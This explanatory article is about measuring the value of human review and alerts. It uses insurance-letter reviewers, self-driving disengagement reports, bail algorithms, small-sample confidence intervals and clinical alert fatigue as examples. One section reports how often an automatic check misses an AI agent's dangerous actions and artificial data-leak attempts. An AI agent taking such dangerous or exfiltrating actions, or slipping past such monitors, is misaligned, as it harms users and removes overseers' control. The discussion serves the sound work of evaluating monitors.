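A yield can also change when neither the AI nor the reviewer has. Suppose that in January the office handles 900 simple claims, of which the AI gets 2% wrong, and 100 complex ones, of which it gets 42% wrong, for the usual total of 60 errors. After a storm in June, half of the 1,000 claims are complex, so the AI makes 220 errors. If the reviewer's habits stay the same for both kinds of claim, the overall yield rises from 45% to 73%, even though the yield for each kind stays the same, at about 22% for simple claims and 83% for complex ones.

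From 2014 until this year, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements. These reports show how hard such comparisons become when the data leave out the conditions. Waymo (2019) announced that its disengagement rate had halved in 2018, to one per 11,017 miles. It later said that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology (quoted in Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*).

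*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that cars driven mainly on highways will probably disengage less often than cars on crowded city streets. Suppose a car disengages once per 10,000 miles on highways and once per 1,000 miles in the city. Over 100,000 miles, it will disengage 19 times if 90% of the driving is on highways and 91 times if 90% is in the city. Two companies with identical cars could therefore report disengagement rates that differ by a factor of almost five.

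Companies could also change what they counted. According to *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, Apple reported every kind of disengagement for half a year, including ordinary software warnings, and its numbers became much better when it switched to reporting only significant ones.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that data like these can be accurate and useful for monitoring without supporting a ranking of companies. They propose that anyone making such a comparison first show that the measured event reflects safety, that each system had a comparable number of chances to fail, and that the driving conditions and reporting practices match. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) likewise describes the reports in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) as "not designed for comparative analysis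 across companies". The reports also left out private roads, other states and cars already in commercial service.

The new rules took effect on April 28, 2026, and California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) set August 26 as the start of monthly reporting. A test driver's takeover now counts only if it was a response to a system failure, which the DMV describes as a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. For each failure, the company reports the time, location and cause.

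Hard braking is a useful addition because it doesn't depend on a person deciding to intervene. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies testing cars to report when the system brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

Companies must report each test car's total autonomous miles, split between testing with and without a driver, but the rule still doesn't ask for miles by type of road. A researcher can see that a failure happened in the middle of San Francisco but not how many miles the company drove there without a failure. The old and new counts also measure different events, so researchers can't combine them into a single trend.

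A better comparison states its baseline and matches the conditions. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same cities and found that Waymo's had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. This comparison is much more informative about safety than a disengagement rate, although the two groups may still use different roads within a city. The IIHS wants federal regulators to make all companies disclose their mileage so that others can calculate crash rates.

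### What a falling yield means

Test drivers may also take over less often because they have come to trust the car, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes. The number of disengagements then falls even if the software hasn't changed. Distrust could instead keep the number high. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes research in which disengagements by the car itself became rarer while takeovers by drivers stayed common, and attributes this to a lack of trust. But drivers might also have been noticing dangers that the cars didn't detect, and a count of takeovers can't show which explanation is right.

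Intervention yield has the same ambiguity. The reviewer's yield fell from 45% to 30% when better templates halved the insurance AI's errors, but the log could have looked the same if the reviewer had stopped paying attention instead.

| | Before | Better AI | Less attentive reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors by the AI | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Changes by the reviewer | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Corrections | 36 | 18 | 18 |
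| Intervention yield | 45% | 30% | 30% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Errors in unchanged letters | 20 of 920 | 10 of 940 | 40 of 940 |
| Wrong letters sent | 40 | 28 | 58 |

In both cases the reviewer makes 60 changes and 18 corrections. Customers receive 12 fewer wrong letters than before with the better AI, and 18 more with the less attentive reviewer. A manager who cut back on review because of the lower yield might be right in the first case, but in the second would be ignoring a reviewer who needs help.

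The missing measurement is the number of errors in the unchanged letters. An expert who rechecks a random sample of 200 of these letters should find about 2 errors in the first case and 8 or 9 in the second. Adding the estimated number of missed errors to the number the reviewer caught gives the AI's error rate and the reviewer's catch rate.

But a lower catch rate doesn't always mean the reviewer is paying less attention. A better AI may stop making obvious mistakes and leave only subtle ones, which any reviewer would find harder to catch. The office can help distinguish the two cases by planting errors and keeping their difficulty constant. If the reviewer still catches as many planted errors as last year but fewer real ones, the real errors have probably become harder to spot.

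### Why the bail studies disagree

The two bail studies seem to reach opposite conclusions about human judgment, but they used different algorithms and set the baseline differently. In Dane County, the judge's decisions led to much less unnecessary cash bail than following the risk score would have. In the mid-Atlantic city, about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the Dane County score's recommendations unchanged, and these tended to be harsher than the judge's decisions. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with their algorithm at the same release rate, so the algorithm's harshness or leniency couldn't affect the result.

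Suppose a judge demands cash from 300 of 1,000 defendants, including 180 who would have committed no crime if released without it. Following a score would mean demanding cash from 450, including 240 such people. That is 60 more unnecessary demands, so the judge looks better on that measure. But if cash were demanded only from the 300 people the score rated most dangerous, perhaps 150 of the demands would be unnecessary, and the score would look better than the judge, whose decisions haven't changed. A comparison at the Dane County score's original cutoff can't rule out that the score would have improved in this way, though it might not have.

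The studies also counted different errors. Only the Dane County study treated unnecessary cash bail as an error in its own right. A judge who was good at sparing harmless people from cash bail could do well in that study and still do badly in the mid-Atlantic study for releasing people who then missed court.

Finally, the Dane County results come from a single judge, who may have been unusually good or had more information than the judges in the other city.

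## How much can a small number of interventions show?

Even against a fair baseline, a yield can be high or low by luck. A reviewer who makes 3 corrections in 5 changes has a yield of 60%. So does a reviewer who makes 60 corrections in 100 changes, but the second figure is much better evidence of how that reviewer will do next month.

Three of those five changes were corrections, but the yield the reviewer would have over a very long run of similar letters is uncertain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats tests of AI models the same way, as if the questions were drawn at random from a much larger unseen set. The difference between the yield in the sample and the long-run yield is sampling error. A 95% confidence interval is a range for the long-run yield, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value about 95 times in 100.

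### The Wilson interval

The textbook interval for a share p observed in n cases is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 3 corrections in 5 interventions, the textbook 95% confidence interval for the yield is 17% to 103%, although a yield can't exceed 100%. For 0 in 20 it is 0% to 0%, as if a correction could never happen. Larger samples don't reliably fix the problem. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that when the true rate is 0.5%, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 cases but only 79.2% of the time with 592.

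For samples of 40 or fewer they recommend the Wilson interval or a similar one called the Jeffreys interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, likewise recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests of AI models. The Wilson interval includes every long-run share that would make the observed result unsurprising. NIST's *Confidence intervals* gives a formula equivalent to this one, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

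(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 3 in 5, the interval is (0.6 + 0.384 ± 1.96 × √(0.048 + 0.0384)) ÷ 1.768, or 23% to 88%, so the reviewer could be right anywhere from about a quarter of the time to nearly nine times in ten. For 60 in 100, the interval is 50% to 69%.

Of the insurance reviewer's 80 changes, 36 were corrections, a yield of 45% with an interval of 35% to 56%. Another 16 were harmful overrides, a share of 20% with an interval of 13% to 30%. Even the lowest plausible yield is above the highest plausible harmful share, so the changes seem worth making. But the office needed a yield of about 51% to cover the cost of reading all the letters, which is inside the yield's interval, so one month of data can't settle whether the review covers its cost.

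### When nothing has happened yet

If 20 interventions have produced no corrections, the long-run yield could still be as high as about 15%. This comes from the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% limit on an event's rate at about 3/n when the event has not occurred in n cases. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons.

Suppose an event has probability r in each case, independently of the others. The chance that it never occurs in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper limit on r is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is close to 3/n for large n. The approximation is good even at n = 20, where it gives 15% and the exact limit is 14%.

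Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injury to a major blood vessel. The data were compatible with a risk of up to 0.4% or up to 12%, depending on the series. Some surgeons had nonetheless recommended the operation as the method of choice.

The limit is a worst case, not an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators have drug companies use the rule to assign a frequency to some side effects that never appeared in trials, which can make them look more common than they are. For a trial of 300 patients, the rule gives 1% even for a side effect that affects one person in a million.

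The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed the event. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, looked for faults in tests of AI agents by reading records of the agents' work. To rule out a fault rate above 5%, readers who notice every fault would need 3/0.05 = 60 records without one. Mohl and colleagues assumed that human readers notice 80% of faults and AI scanners 50%, so they set the minimum at about 75 records for people (60 ÷ 0.8) and 120 for scanners (60 ÷ 0.5).

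### The 52 dangerous actions

The 17% miss rate that Anthropic reported in March 2026 for auto mode's automatic check came from only 52 dangerous actions. Nine is the only whole number of cases that gives 17%, and the Wilson interval for 9 in 52 is 9% to 30%. The check might miss one dangerous action in eleven or almost one in three. (The same results give a 6.6% miss rate for the check's first stage, which no whole number out of 52 produces, so some of the figures may be averages over several runs.)

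Anthropic also tested the check on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and it missed 5.7%. The interval for that figure is narrow, at 4% to 7%, but it applies only to artificial attempts of one kind. Testing more of them would narrow the interval further but provide no more information about the real actions.

Sets of real interventions stay small because the agent must first attempt something dangerous, and then someone has to notice and label it. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous and people notice half of those. Collecting 52 cases would take about a million actions. Halving the width of the interval would take roughly four times as many cases, and so about four million actions. Labelling can also be expensive. Bowyer and colleagues cite a set of 510 legal contracts whose labels cost an estimated $2 million because law students and experienced attorneys had to check them.

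A small set also makes it hard to tell whether a new version is better. Suppose an updated check catches four of the nine missed actions and everything the old version caught, cutting the miss rate from 17% to 10%. Running both versions on the same actions is the right design because, as Miller explains, it removes the noise from some cases being harder than others. But the two versions disagree on only four actions. If they were equally good, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all four disagreements favoured the same version, so this is weak evidence of an improvement.

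### Estimating the catch rate

Estimating a catch rate takes a much larger sample than estimating a yield, because a catch rate depends on undetected errors in the outputs nobody changed. Lawyers face the same problem when they search huge collections for documents relevant to a lawsuit and want to know the recall, the share of relevant documents that the search found.

*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes people selling search software for advertising a "margin of error of ±5%", which means only that they drew a random sample of 385 documents. A sample that size can estimate a share of all documents within 5 percentage points, since 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² is about 385, but recall is the share of relevant documents that the search finds. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) points out that estimating recall that precisely requires a sample containing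 about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of documents are relevant, that takes a sample of 38,500. At the insurance office, where 6% of letters are wrong, a sample would need about 6,400 letters to include 385 wrong ones.

The office can manage with fewer because an expert has already graded the 80 changed letters. Only the 920 unchanged ones need sampling. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, sets out this approach of estimating the two groups separately. For the letters, it becomes

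catch rate = corrections ÷ (corrections + failed corrections + unchanged letters × error rate in the audit)

Suppose the expert rechecks 200 unchanged letters, chosen at random, and finds 4 errors, or 2%. That suggests about 18 errors among all 920, so the estimated catch rate is 36 ÷ (36 + 4 + 18), or 62%. But the interval for 4 in 200 is 0.8% to 5%, which means between 7 and 46 missed errors and a catch rate anywhere from 42% to 76%. (The true range is a little narrower because the expert has read more than a fifth of the unchanged letters.)

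To work out how many letters to audit, the office should start from the precision it needs. Suppose it wants this month's catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. With 60 errors in total, 10 more or fewer missed errors would shift the catch rate by roughly that much. The audit therefore has to estimate the error rate among the 920 letters to within 10/920, or 1.1 points, when the expected rate is 20/920, or 2.2%. The usual formula gives

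1.96² × 0.0217 × 0.9783 ÷ 0.0109² ≈ 690 letters

Since there are only 920 letters, the office can reduce this to 690 ÷ (1 + 690/920), or about 400. The office could have found this month's yield exactly by grading just the 80 changed letters.

A margin of error of 1.1 points is small in absolute terms, but it is half of the 2.2% rate being estimated. For this reason, McGrath and Burke (2024) argue in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events* that the margin for a rare event should be set relative to its rate.

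Very small audits usually make the reviewer look better than they should. If the expert rechecked only 20 unchanged letters, they would have about a 64% chance of finding no errors. The estimated catch rate would then be 36/40, or 90%, although the true rate is 60%. Webber notes that people who evaluate their own work therefore have an incentive to sample less. Reporting the interval with the estimate removes most of that incentive, because readers can then see how wide the range from a very small audit is.

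When errors are rare, a few mistakes by the expert can distort the estimate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers violations that occur in 0.1% of items. If the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless items, about half of all the flagged items are harmless. In the insurance office, an expert who wrongly marked 1% of the 900 good unchanged letters as errors would add 9 imaginary errors to the 20 real ones, and the catch rate would look like 52% instead of 60%. A second expert should check every error the first one finds, which takes little time because there are few of them.

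The office can also check a larger share of the letters that are likely to contain errors. In its usual mix of claims, about 14 of the 20 missed errors are in the 70 or so unchanged letters about complex claims. An expert with time for 200 letters could read all 70 of those, plus 130 of the 850 simple ones chosen at random, and multiply the errors found in the simple group by 850/130. Without the multiplication, the share of errors in the sample would make the reviewer look far worse than they are. This method cuts the margin of error for the number of missed errors by about a third compared with drawing 200 letters from the whole pile. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) describes it and more aggressive versions.

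### The best and worst reviewers

Suppose ten reviewers all have a long-run yield of 45% and each makes 20 changes. By luck alone, the best will typically score around 60% and the worst around 30%. A manager who promoted the best and retrained the worst would be responding to noise. Next month both would probably score closer to 45%, which could make the retraining look like a success.

Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each score towards the group average, and it moves scores based on few cases the most. A simple way is to add K imaginary interventions with the average yield to everyone's record:

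adjusted yield = (corrections + K × group average) ÷ (interventions + K)

With a group average of 45% and K = 20, everyone gets 9 extra corrections in 20 extra interventions.

| Reviewer | Corrections | Raw yield | Adjusted yield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% |
| B | 70 of 100 | 70% | 66% |
| C | 1 of 10 | 10% | 33% |

Reviewer A has the highest raw yield, but B is the better bet.

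The right K depends on how much the reviewers really differ. If they are nearly alike, K should be large, because most of the variation in their scores is luck. The office can estimate K from the statistical reliability of the scores, which equals n ÷ (n + K) when everyone has n cases. For the airport screeners, the 93 planted images needed for a reliability of 0.7 and the 159 needed for 0.8 both give a K of about 40. A screener who had seen only 40 images should have been judged half on their own score and half on the average. By the last half-year, when the screeners' scores had bunched together near the top, K had doubled to about 80.

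Shrinkage gives better estimates on average, but it can be wrong about an individual. Reviewer C may be doing harm despite an adjusted yield of 33%, so there is reason to look at more of C's letters. The reviewers also have to be comparable. If C handles only storm claims, C's yield shouldn't be shrunk towards the average for everyone else.

In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues allowed for the sampling error in each judge's estimate before calculating what share of judges did worse than the algorithm. A simple count of the judges who scored above and below the algorithm would have reflected luck as well as real differences.

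### When 100 cases are worth fewer

The intervals so far assume that cases are independent, but errors often cluster. If one template has a faulty clause, every letter based on it will have the same error, and a reviewer who spots the error once will probably fix it every time.

Suppose the reviewer with 60 corrections in 100 changes had changed five letters from each of 20 templates, and for each template got either all five right or all five wrong. The 100 changes would then carry only as much information as 20 changes with 12 corrections, and the interval would widen from 50% to 69% to a range of 39% to 78%.

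Miller found a large effect of this kind in a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, which determines the width of the interval, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. In another reading test the standard error grew by only 10%, so the correction has to be calculated each time. It compares every pair of results within a cluster and widens the interval if paired results tend to fall on the same side of the average. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, does the calculation. However, Bowyer and colleagues found that with few clusters even the corrected intervals were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave reliable ones.

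Looking at the data repeatedly also weakens the evidence. Suppose the office compares two equally good reviewers after each of five equal batches of letters, and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level. The chance of wrongly finding a difference is about 14%. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes the same bias in legal searches, where teams often use one sample both to decide when to stop and to report how well the search went. The office can avoid this bias by fixing the number of letters in advance, or by drawing a fresh sample for the final figure.

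Splitting one sample into many categories causes two problems. First, each category is small. If the 80 changes cover ten types of claim, there are about eight of each, and a category with 4 corrections out of 8 has an interval of 22% to 78%. The problem is worse for rare categories. *ProxyGuard* (2026) gives the example of a group that makes up 2% of records, so finding 500 cases means screening roughly 25,000 records. Second, at least one category is likely to look unusual by chance. With 20 independent categories and a 5% false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

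Ignoring the categories is also risky, because the AI may be much worse at some types of claim than others. The office should choose the two or three types that matter most before looking at the results, and check any surprising result for the other types on next month's letters.

### What a small team can conclude

A team with five interventions should report "3 of 5 (23% to 88%)" rather than "60%", so that readers can see how uncertain the estimate is and other teams can add the counts to their own.

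Pooling interventions over time helps more than any refinement of the formula. If the team keeps making 3 corrections in 5 interventions each month, after a year it has 36 in 60, with an interval of 47% to 71%. This works only while the AI, the reviewers and the mix of work stay roughly the same. The team should start a new count for each new version of the AI, although it can use the old yield as the average towards which it shrinks the new estimate.

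Teams should be slowest to act when a check has caught nothing so far. How long they should wait depends on what the check is meant to prevent. If a review costs $5 and a wrong letter costs $200, review has to correct at least one letter in 40 to pay for itself. By the rule of three, 120 reviews without a correction would be fairly strong evidence that it doesn't. But for the $1 million database, where the break-even point was one prevented loss in 200,000 reviews, the same rule would require 600,000 reviews without a prevented loss, which a small team may never reach.

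To judge a check against such rare disasters, the team needs other evidence, such as losses at other companies or near misses in its own records. It should also plant some errors before removing the check, since a reviewer may be catching nothing because they have stopped reading.

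## Why do people stop responding to alerts?

If errors are rare, most alerts will be false even when the alarm is accurate. Suppose the insurance office improves its AI until only 1% of the letters are wrong, and no longer has the reviewer read them all. Instead, a program scans the letters and alerts the reviewer to each suspicious one. The program catches 90% of the wrong letters and wrongly flags 5% of the right ones. In 10,000 letters it raises 585 alerts, of which 90 (15%) are real. If the AI improves again and only 0.1% of the letters are wrong, fewer than 2% of the alerts are real.

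| | 1% of letters wrong | 0.1% of letters wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong letters | 100 | 10 |
| Real alerts | 90 | 9 |
| False alerts | 495 | 500 |
| All alerts | 585 | 509 |
| Positive predictive value | 15% | 1.8% |

The alarm works equally well in both cases, but its alerts are less worth checking when the AI is better. The better AI makes fewer errors, while the alarm still flags about as many correct letters by mistake. The reviewer used to find one wrong letter in every six or seven alerts and now finds one in about 57.

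Making the program better at catching errors would barely help. If it caught all 100 wrong letters in the first case, 17% of the alerts would be real instead of 15%. For half of the alerts to be real, the office would have to cut the share of correct letters that the program flags from 5% to 0.9% in the first case, and to 0.09% once the AI had improved.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made the same argument about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning system with a low false alarm rate will mostly warn drivers about collisions that were not going to happen. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Axelsson with working out the same problem for software that detects network attacks.

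People who get mostly false alerts may learn not to trust them. Researchers have also proposed that people may get more alerts than they can take in, or see the same one so often that they stop noticing it. Even someone who checks every alert can miss a real error, because people are bad at spotting things they rarely see.

### Learned distrust

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) set out to measure the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have heard too many false alarms ignore true ones. They gave 138 students a demanding hand-eye task and interrupted it with aircraft cockpit alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% answered all or none.

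Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. An insurance reviewer who opened a random 15% of the 585 alerts would find only about 14 of the 90 wrong letters. At the office's usual costs of $5 per review and $200 per wrong letter, and assuming the reviewer fixes any error found, an alert is worth opening if it has more than a 2.5% chance of being real. The reviewer should therefore open all 585, which would cost $2,925 and avoid $18,000 in errors.

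After the AI improves, the chance is only 1.8%. Opening every alert would cost about $2,500 and save $1,800, so a reviewer would be right to ignore them all. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) suggests that people can make such trade-offs well. Participants in its experiment earned bonuses for keeping up with a background task and for responding quickly to warnings. They responded quickly when most warnings were real, slowly when few were, and sometimes quickly and sometimes slowly in between. Their strategies were close to the best possible for those payoffs. But the experiment set the payoffs, while a doctor or an office worker has to guess how much harm a missed warning would do.

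In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, though, participants only partly adapted to how informative the warnings were, and kept responding to worthless ones until the end of the experiment. The study also suggests separating two kinds of trust: compliance, which means acting when a warning appears, and reliance, which means assuming all is well when no warning appears. A reviewer who has stopped opening alerts but still assumes unflagged letters are fine checks nothing, so all 100 wrong letters go out.

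False alarms seem to do more damage than some other faults. In one driving experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, an early warning sound that was only 80% reliable still helped people find road hazards about 400 milliseconds sooner. In another, the unreliable warnings included false alarms and didn't help. The experiments also differed in how common hazards were, so false alarms may not explain the whole difference.

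The best evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar data around 497 alerts at five facilities. Each alert warned the controller that two aircraft were about to come too close, and 47% were false. Controllers at the facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They had often acted before the alert appeared.

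These controllers were watching the same aircraft as the software, so they could judge an alert at a glance. Over half of their alerts were true, a much higher share than the insurance reviewer saw. Also, a comparison of five facilities could easily miss a modest effect.

### Errors that rarely appear

A conscientious reviewer might open all 509 alerts in the second case and still overlook some of the nine wrong letters. Making targets rarer, with no other change to the task, can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

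Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people could tell targets from harmless items about as well when targets were rare as when they were common, but wanted more evidence before saying one was present.

Suppose an airport screener rates how suspicious each bag looks. Harmless bags score 0 on average and dangerous ones 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. A screener who stops every bag scoring above 1.25 misses 11% of the dangerous bags and stops 11% of the harmless ones. If the screener raises the threshold to 2, misses rise to 31% and false alarms fall to 2%, even though the screener is just as able to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones as before.

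If 1% of bags are dangerous, the higher threshold cuts the total number of mistakes in 10,000 bags from about 1,060 to about 260. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible will therefore gradually adopt it. This is worse for the airport, because it means missing 31 dangerous bags instead of 11.

Immediate feedback made the shift larger. When targets are rare, feedback mostly confirms that people were right to say nothing was there, which may teach them to expect nothing. Reviewers who open one false alert after another may learn the same thing. The shift may be smaller in jobs where people seldom learn whether they were right than in laboratory studies that give feedback after every decision. The average shift in the meta-analysis may also be too high, since small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals favour striking results.

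Training doesn't remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers looking for road hazards.

The effect also appears in office work. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people handle 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1%. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", because the more attacks the software removes, the worse people become at catching the rest. At 1%, each participant faced only about three attacks, so the study provides little evidence of any individual's skill.

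### Overload and repetition

Doctors blame "alert fatigue" for many of the warnings they dismiss, but the term covers at least two ideas. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate them in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. One is overload, in which people get too much information and lack the time or attention to pick out what matters. If overload is the cause, clinicians should accept fewer alerts when they have more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts. The other is desensitisation, in which people get used to an alert. If desensitisation is the cause, clinicians should respond well to a new alert at first, then less and less as it is repeated.

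The study covered 112 primary care clinicians in a network of health centres in and around New York City between January 2010 and June 2013. The software showed them 1,266,325 reminders (for example, that a patient was due for a vaccine or a diabetes test) and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them. The reminders are more informative than the drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts and that rate could hardly fall further.

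Ancker and colleagues split the clinicians at the median of each measure and compared how many reminders the two halves accepted:

| | Lower half | Upper half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reminders per visit | 26.7% | 15.8% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 25.4% | 17.0% |
| Illnesses per patient | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| Patients per year | 21.7% | 20.7% |
| Visits per year | 20.6% | 21.8% |

After adjustment for the other factors, acceptance was 30% lower for each extra reminder per visit. If a clinician who gets three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, one who gets four would accept about 14% and one who gets five about 10%. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, meaning the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. The link between acceptance and patients' illnesses narrowly lost statistical significance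 after adjustment.

The amount of work, measured by patients and visits per year, made no detectable difference. But those counts mostly show how much a clinician worked for this organisation, and someone who works two days a week can be as rushed on those days as a full-time colleague. The study had no measure of time pressure, so it can't rule out that being rushed matters.

Nobody assigned reminders to clinicians at random, so these differences may not be effects of the reminders. Dismissing reminders could even lead to more of them. If a clinician dismisses a reminder about a vaccine, the patient still hasn't had the vaccine, and the reminder may come back at the next visit. Clinicians who often dismiss reminders, for any reason, would then get more reminders per visit and more repeats.

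Clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit accepted more of their reminders, which fits badly with a simple overload theory. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured factor explains this, such as how many drugs the patients were taking. Such factors could have influenced the other results as well.

A randomised trial of public health messages by Baseman and colleagues, which Ancker and colleagues cite, found evidence of overload. Each extra message per week reduced the odds that people remembered a message's content by 41%. People are unlikely to act on a message they haven't taken in, though remembering it doesn't mean they will act on it.

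In another cited study, a children's hospital switched off irrelevant drug alerts, and the share of alerts that pharmacists dismissed fell from 93% to 86%. This could have happened without any change in the pharmacists' behaviour. If they dismissed 930 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removed 500 that they always dismissed, they would dismiss 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%. To show that people have become more attentive, a study has to compare their responses to the same kinds of alert before and after the change.

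### Do people get used to an alert?

Ancker and colleagues found little sign that people accept a reminder less often as it becomes familiar. They followed six new reminders for at least six months each, and only one showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall. That reminder was for flu vaccination in patients over 65, and acceptance probably fell because more and more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly before declining, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

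Six reminders are too few to settle the question. These clinicians were already getting thousands a year and may have stopped paying much attention to them before the new ones arrived, which would leave no early peak to detect.

Response rates did fall in an earlier randomised study by Embi and Leonard (2012), from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. The alerts in that study prompted doctors to consider patients for a clinical trial. Recruiting for a trial is an addition to a doctor's normal work, so enthusiasm for it may fade faster than enthusiasm for vaccinating patients.

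Clinicians tend to repeat their first response to an alert. When clinicians in the New York study dismissed a reminder, they dismissed 88% of its later repeats for the same patient, compared with 52% if they had accepted it the first time. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. This could be habit, but it could also be consistency, since a good reason for dismissing an alert often still applies months later.

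### When dismissing an alert is right

A high dismissal rate doesn't show whether doctors are tired of the alerts or right to dismiss them, so someone has to check the dismissals against the patients' records.

In an outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, one of those Poly and colleagues reviewed, doctors dismissed 77% of drug-allergy alerts and 78% of alerts suggesting a change because of a patient's poor kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy dismissals appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. A hospital that looked only at dismissal rates would treat the two kinds of alert as equally useless, even though most of the kidney alerts gave good advice that doctors ignored.

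*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* also found that only 85 of 289 dismissals of kidney alerts (29%) were right. When doctors with the highest dismissal rates dismissed an alert, they were right only slightly less often than other doctors, so a doctor's dismissal rate was a poor guide to their judgment.

The reasons doctors give for dismissing alerts are not a reliable guide either. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewed 496 dismissed alerts about drug interactions and initially judged 68% of the dismissals appropriate. In 121 of those cases, the doctor had promised to monitor the patient as the alert recommended, but the records showed that only 43 patients (36%) were monitored. Across all stated reasons, doctors had both dismissed the alert appropriately and done what they said in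 214 of the 496 cases (43%).

The hospitals in that study had already removed many false alerts from their software, and doctors accepted 40% of the alerts that remained. Even so, about a third of the dismissals in the sample were inappropriate, which suggests that false alarms are not the only reason doctors ignore good warnings. The share for all doctors may be lower, because Slight and colleagues took their sample from the 62 doctors who dismissed alerts most often.

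Dismissing an alert inappropriately can be dangerous. Poly and colleagues describe a study in which Wong and colleagues counted adverse drug events (harm from a drug) among intensive-care patients. There were 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate dismissals and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. These figures include potential as well as definite events, so they don't mean that 16.5 patients in 100 were harmed.

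They also don't show how much harm the doctors would have prevented by following the alerts. Reviewers are more likely to call a dismissal inappropriate when the danger is real, so one would expect more harm in those cases anyway. Measuring the effect of the dismissal would require a comparison with similar patients whose doctors followed the same alert.

The gap in outcomes between inappropriate and appropriate dismissals also varied widely by type of alert. For kidney alerts, there were 30.8 potential or actual problems per 100 dismissals that reviewers judged inappropriate, and none after those they judged appropriate. For dose alerts, the rates were 17.6 and 11.1 per 100, so problems sometimes followed even appropriate dismissals.

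### What junior doctors describe

Logs and chart reviews don't show whether a doctor read the alert. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at 10 Australian hospitals. The doctors described not noticing alerts, dismissing them half-read after recognising the title or colour, and struggling to understand them.

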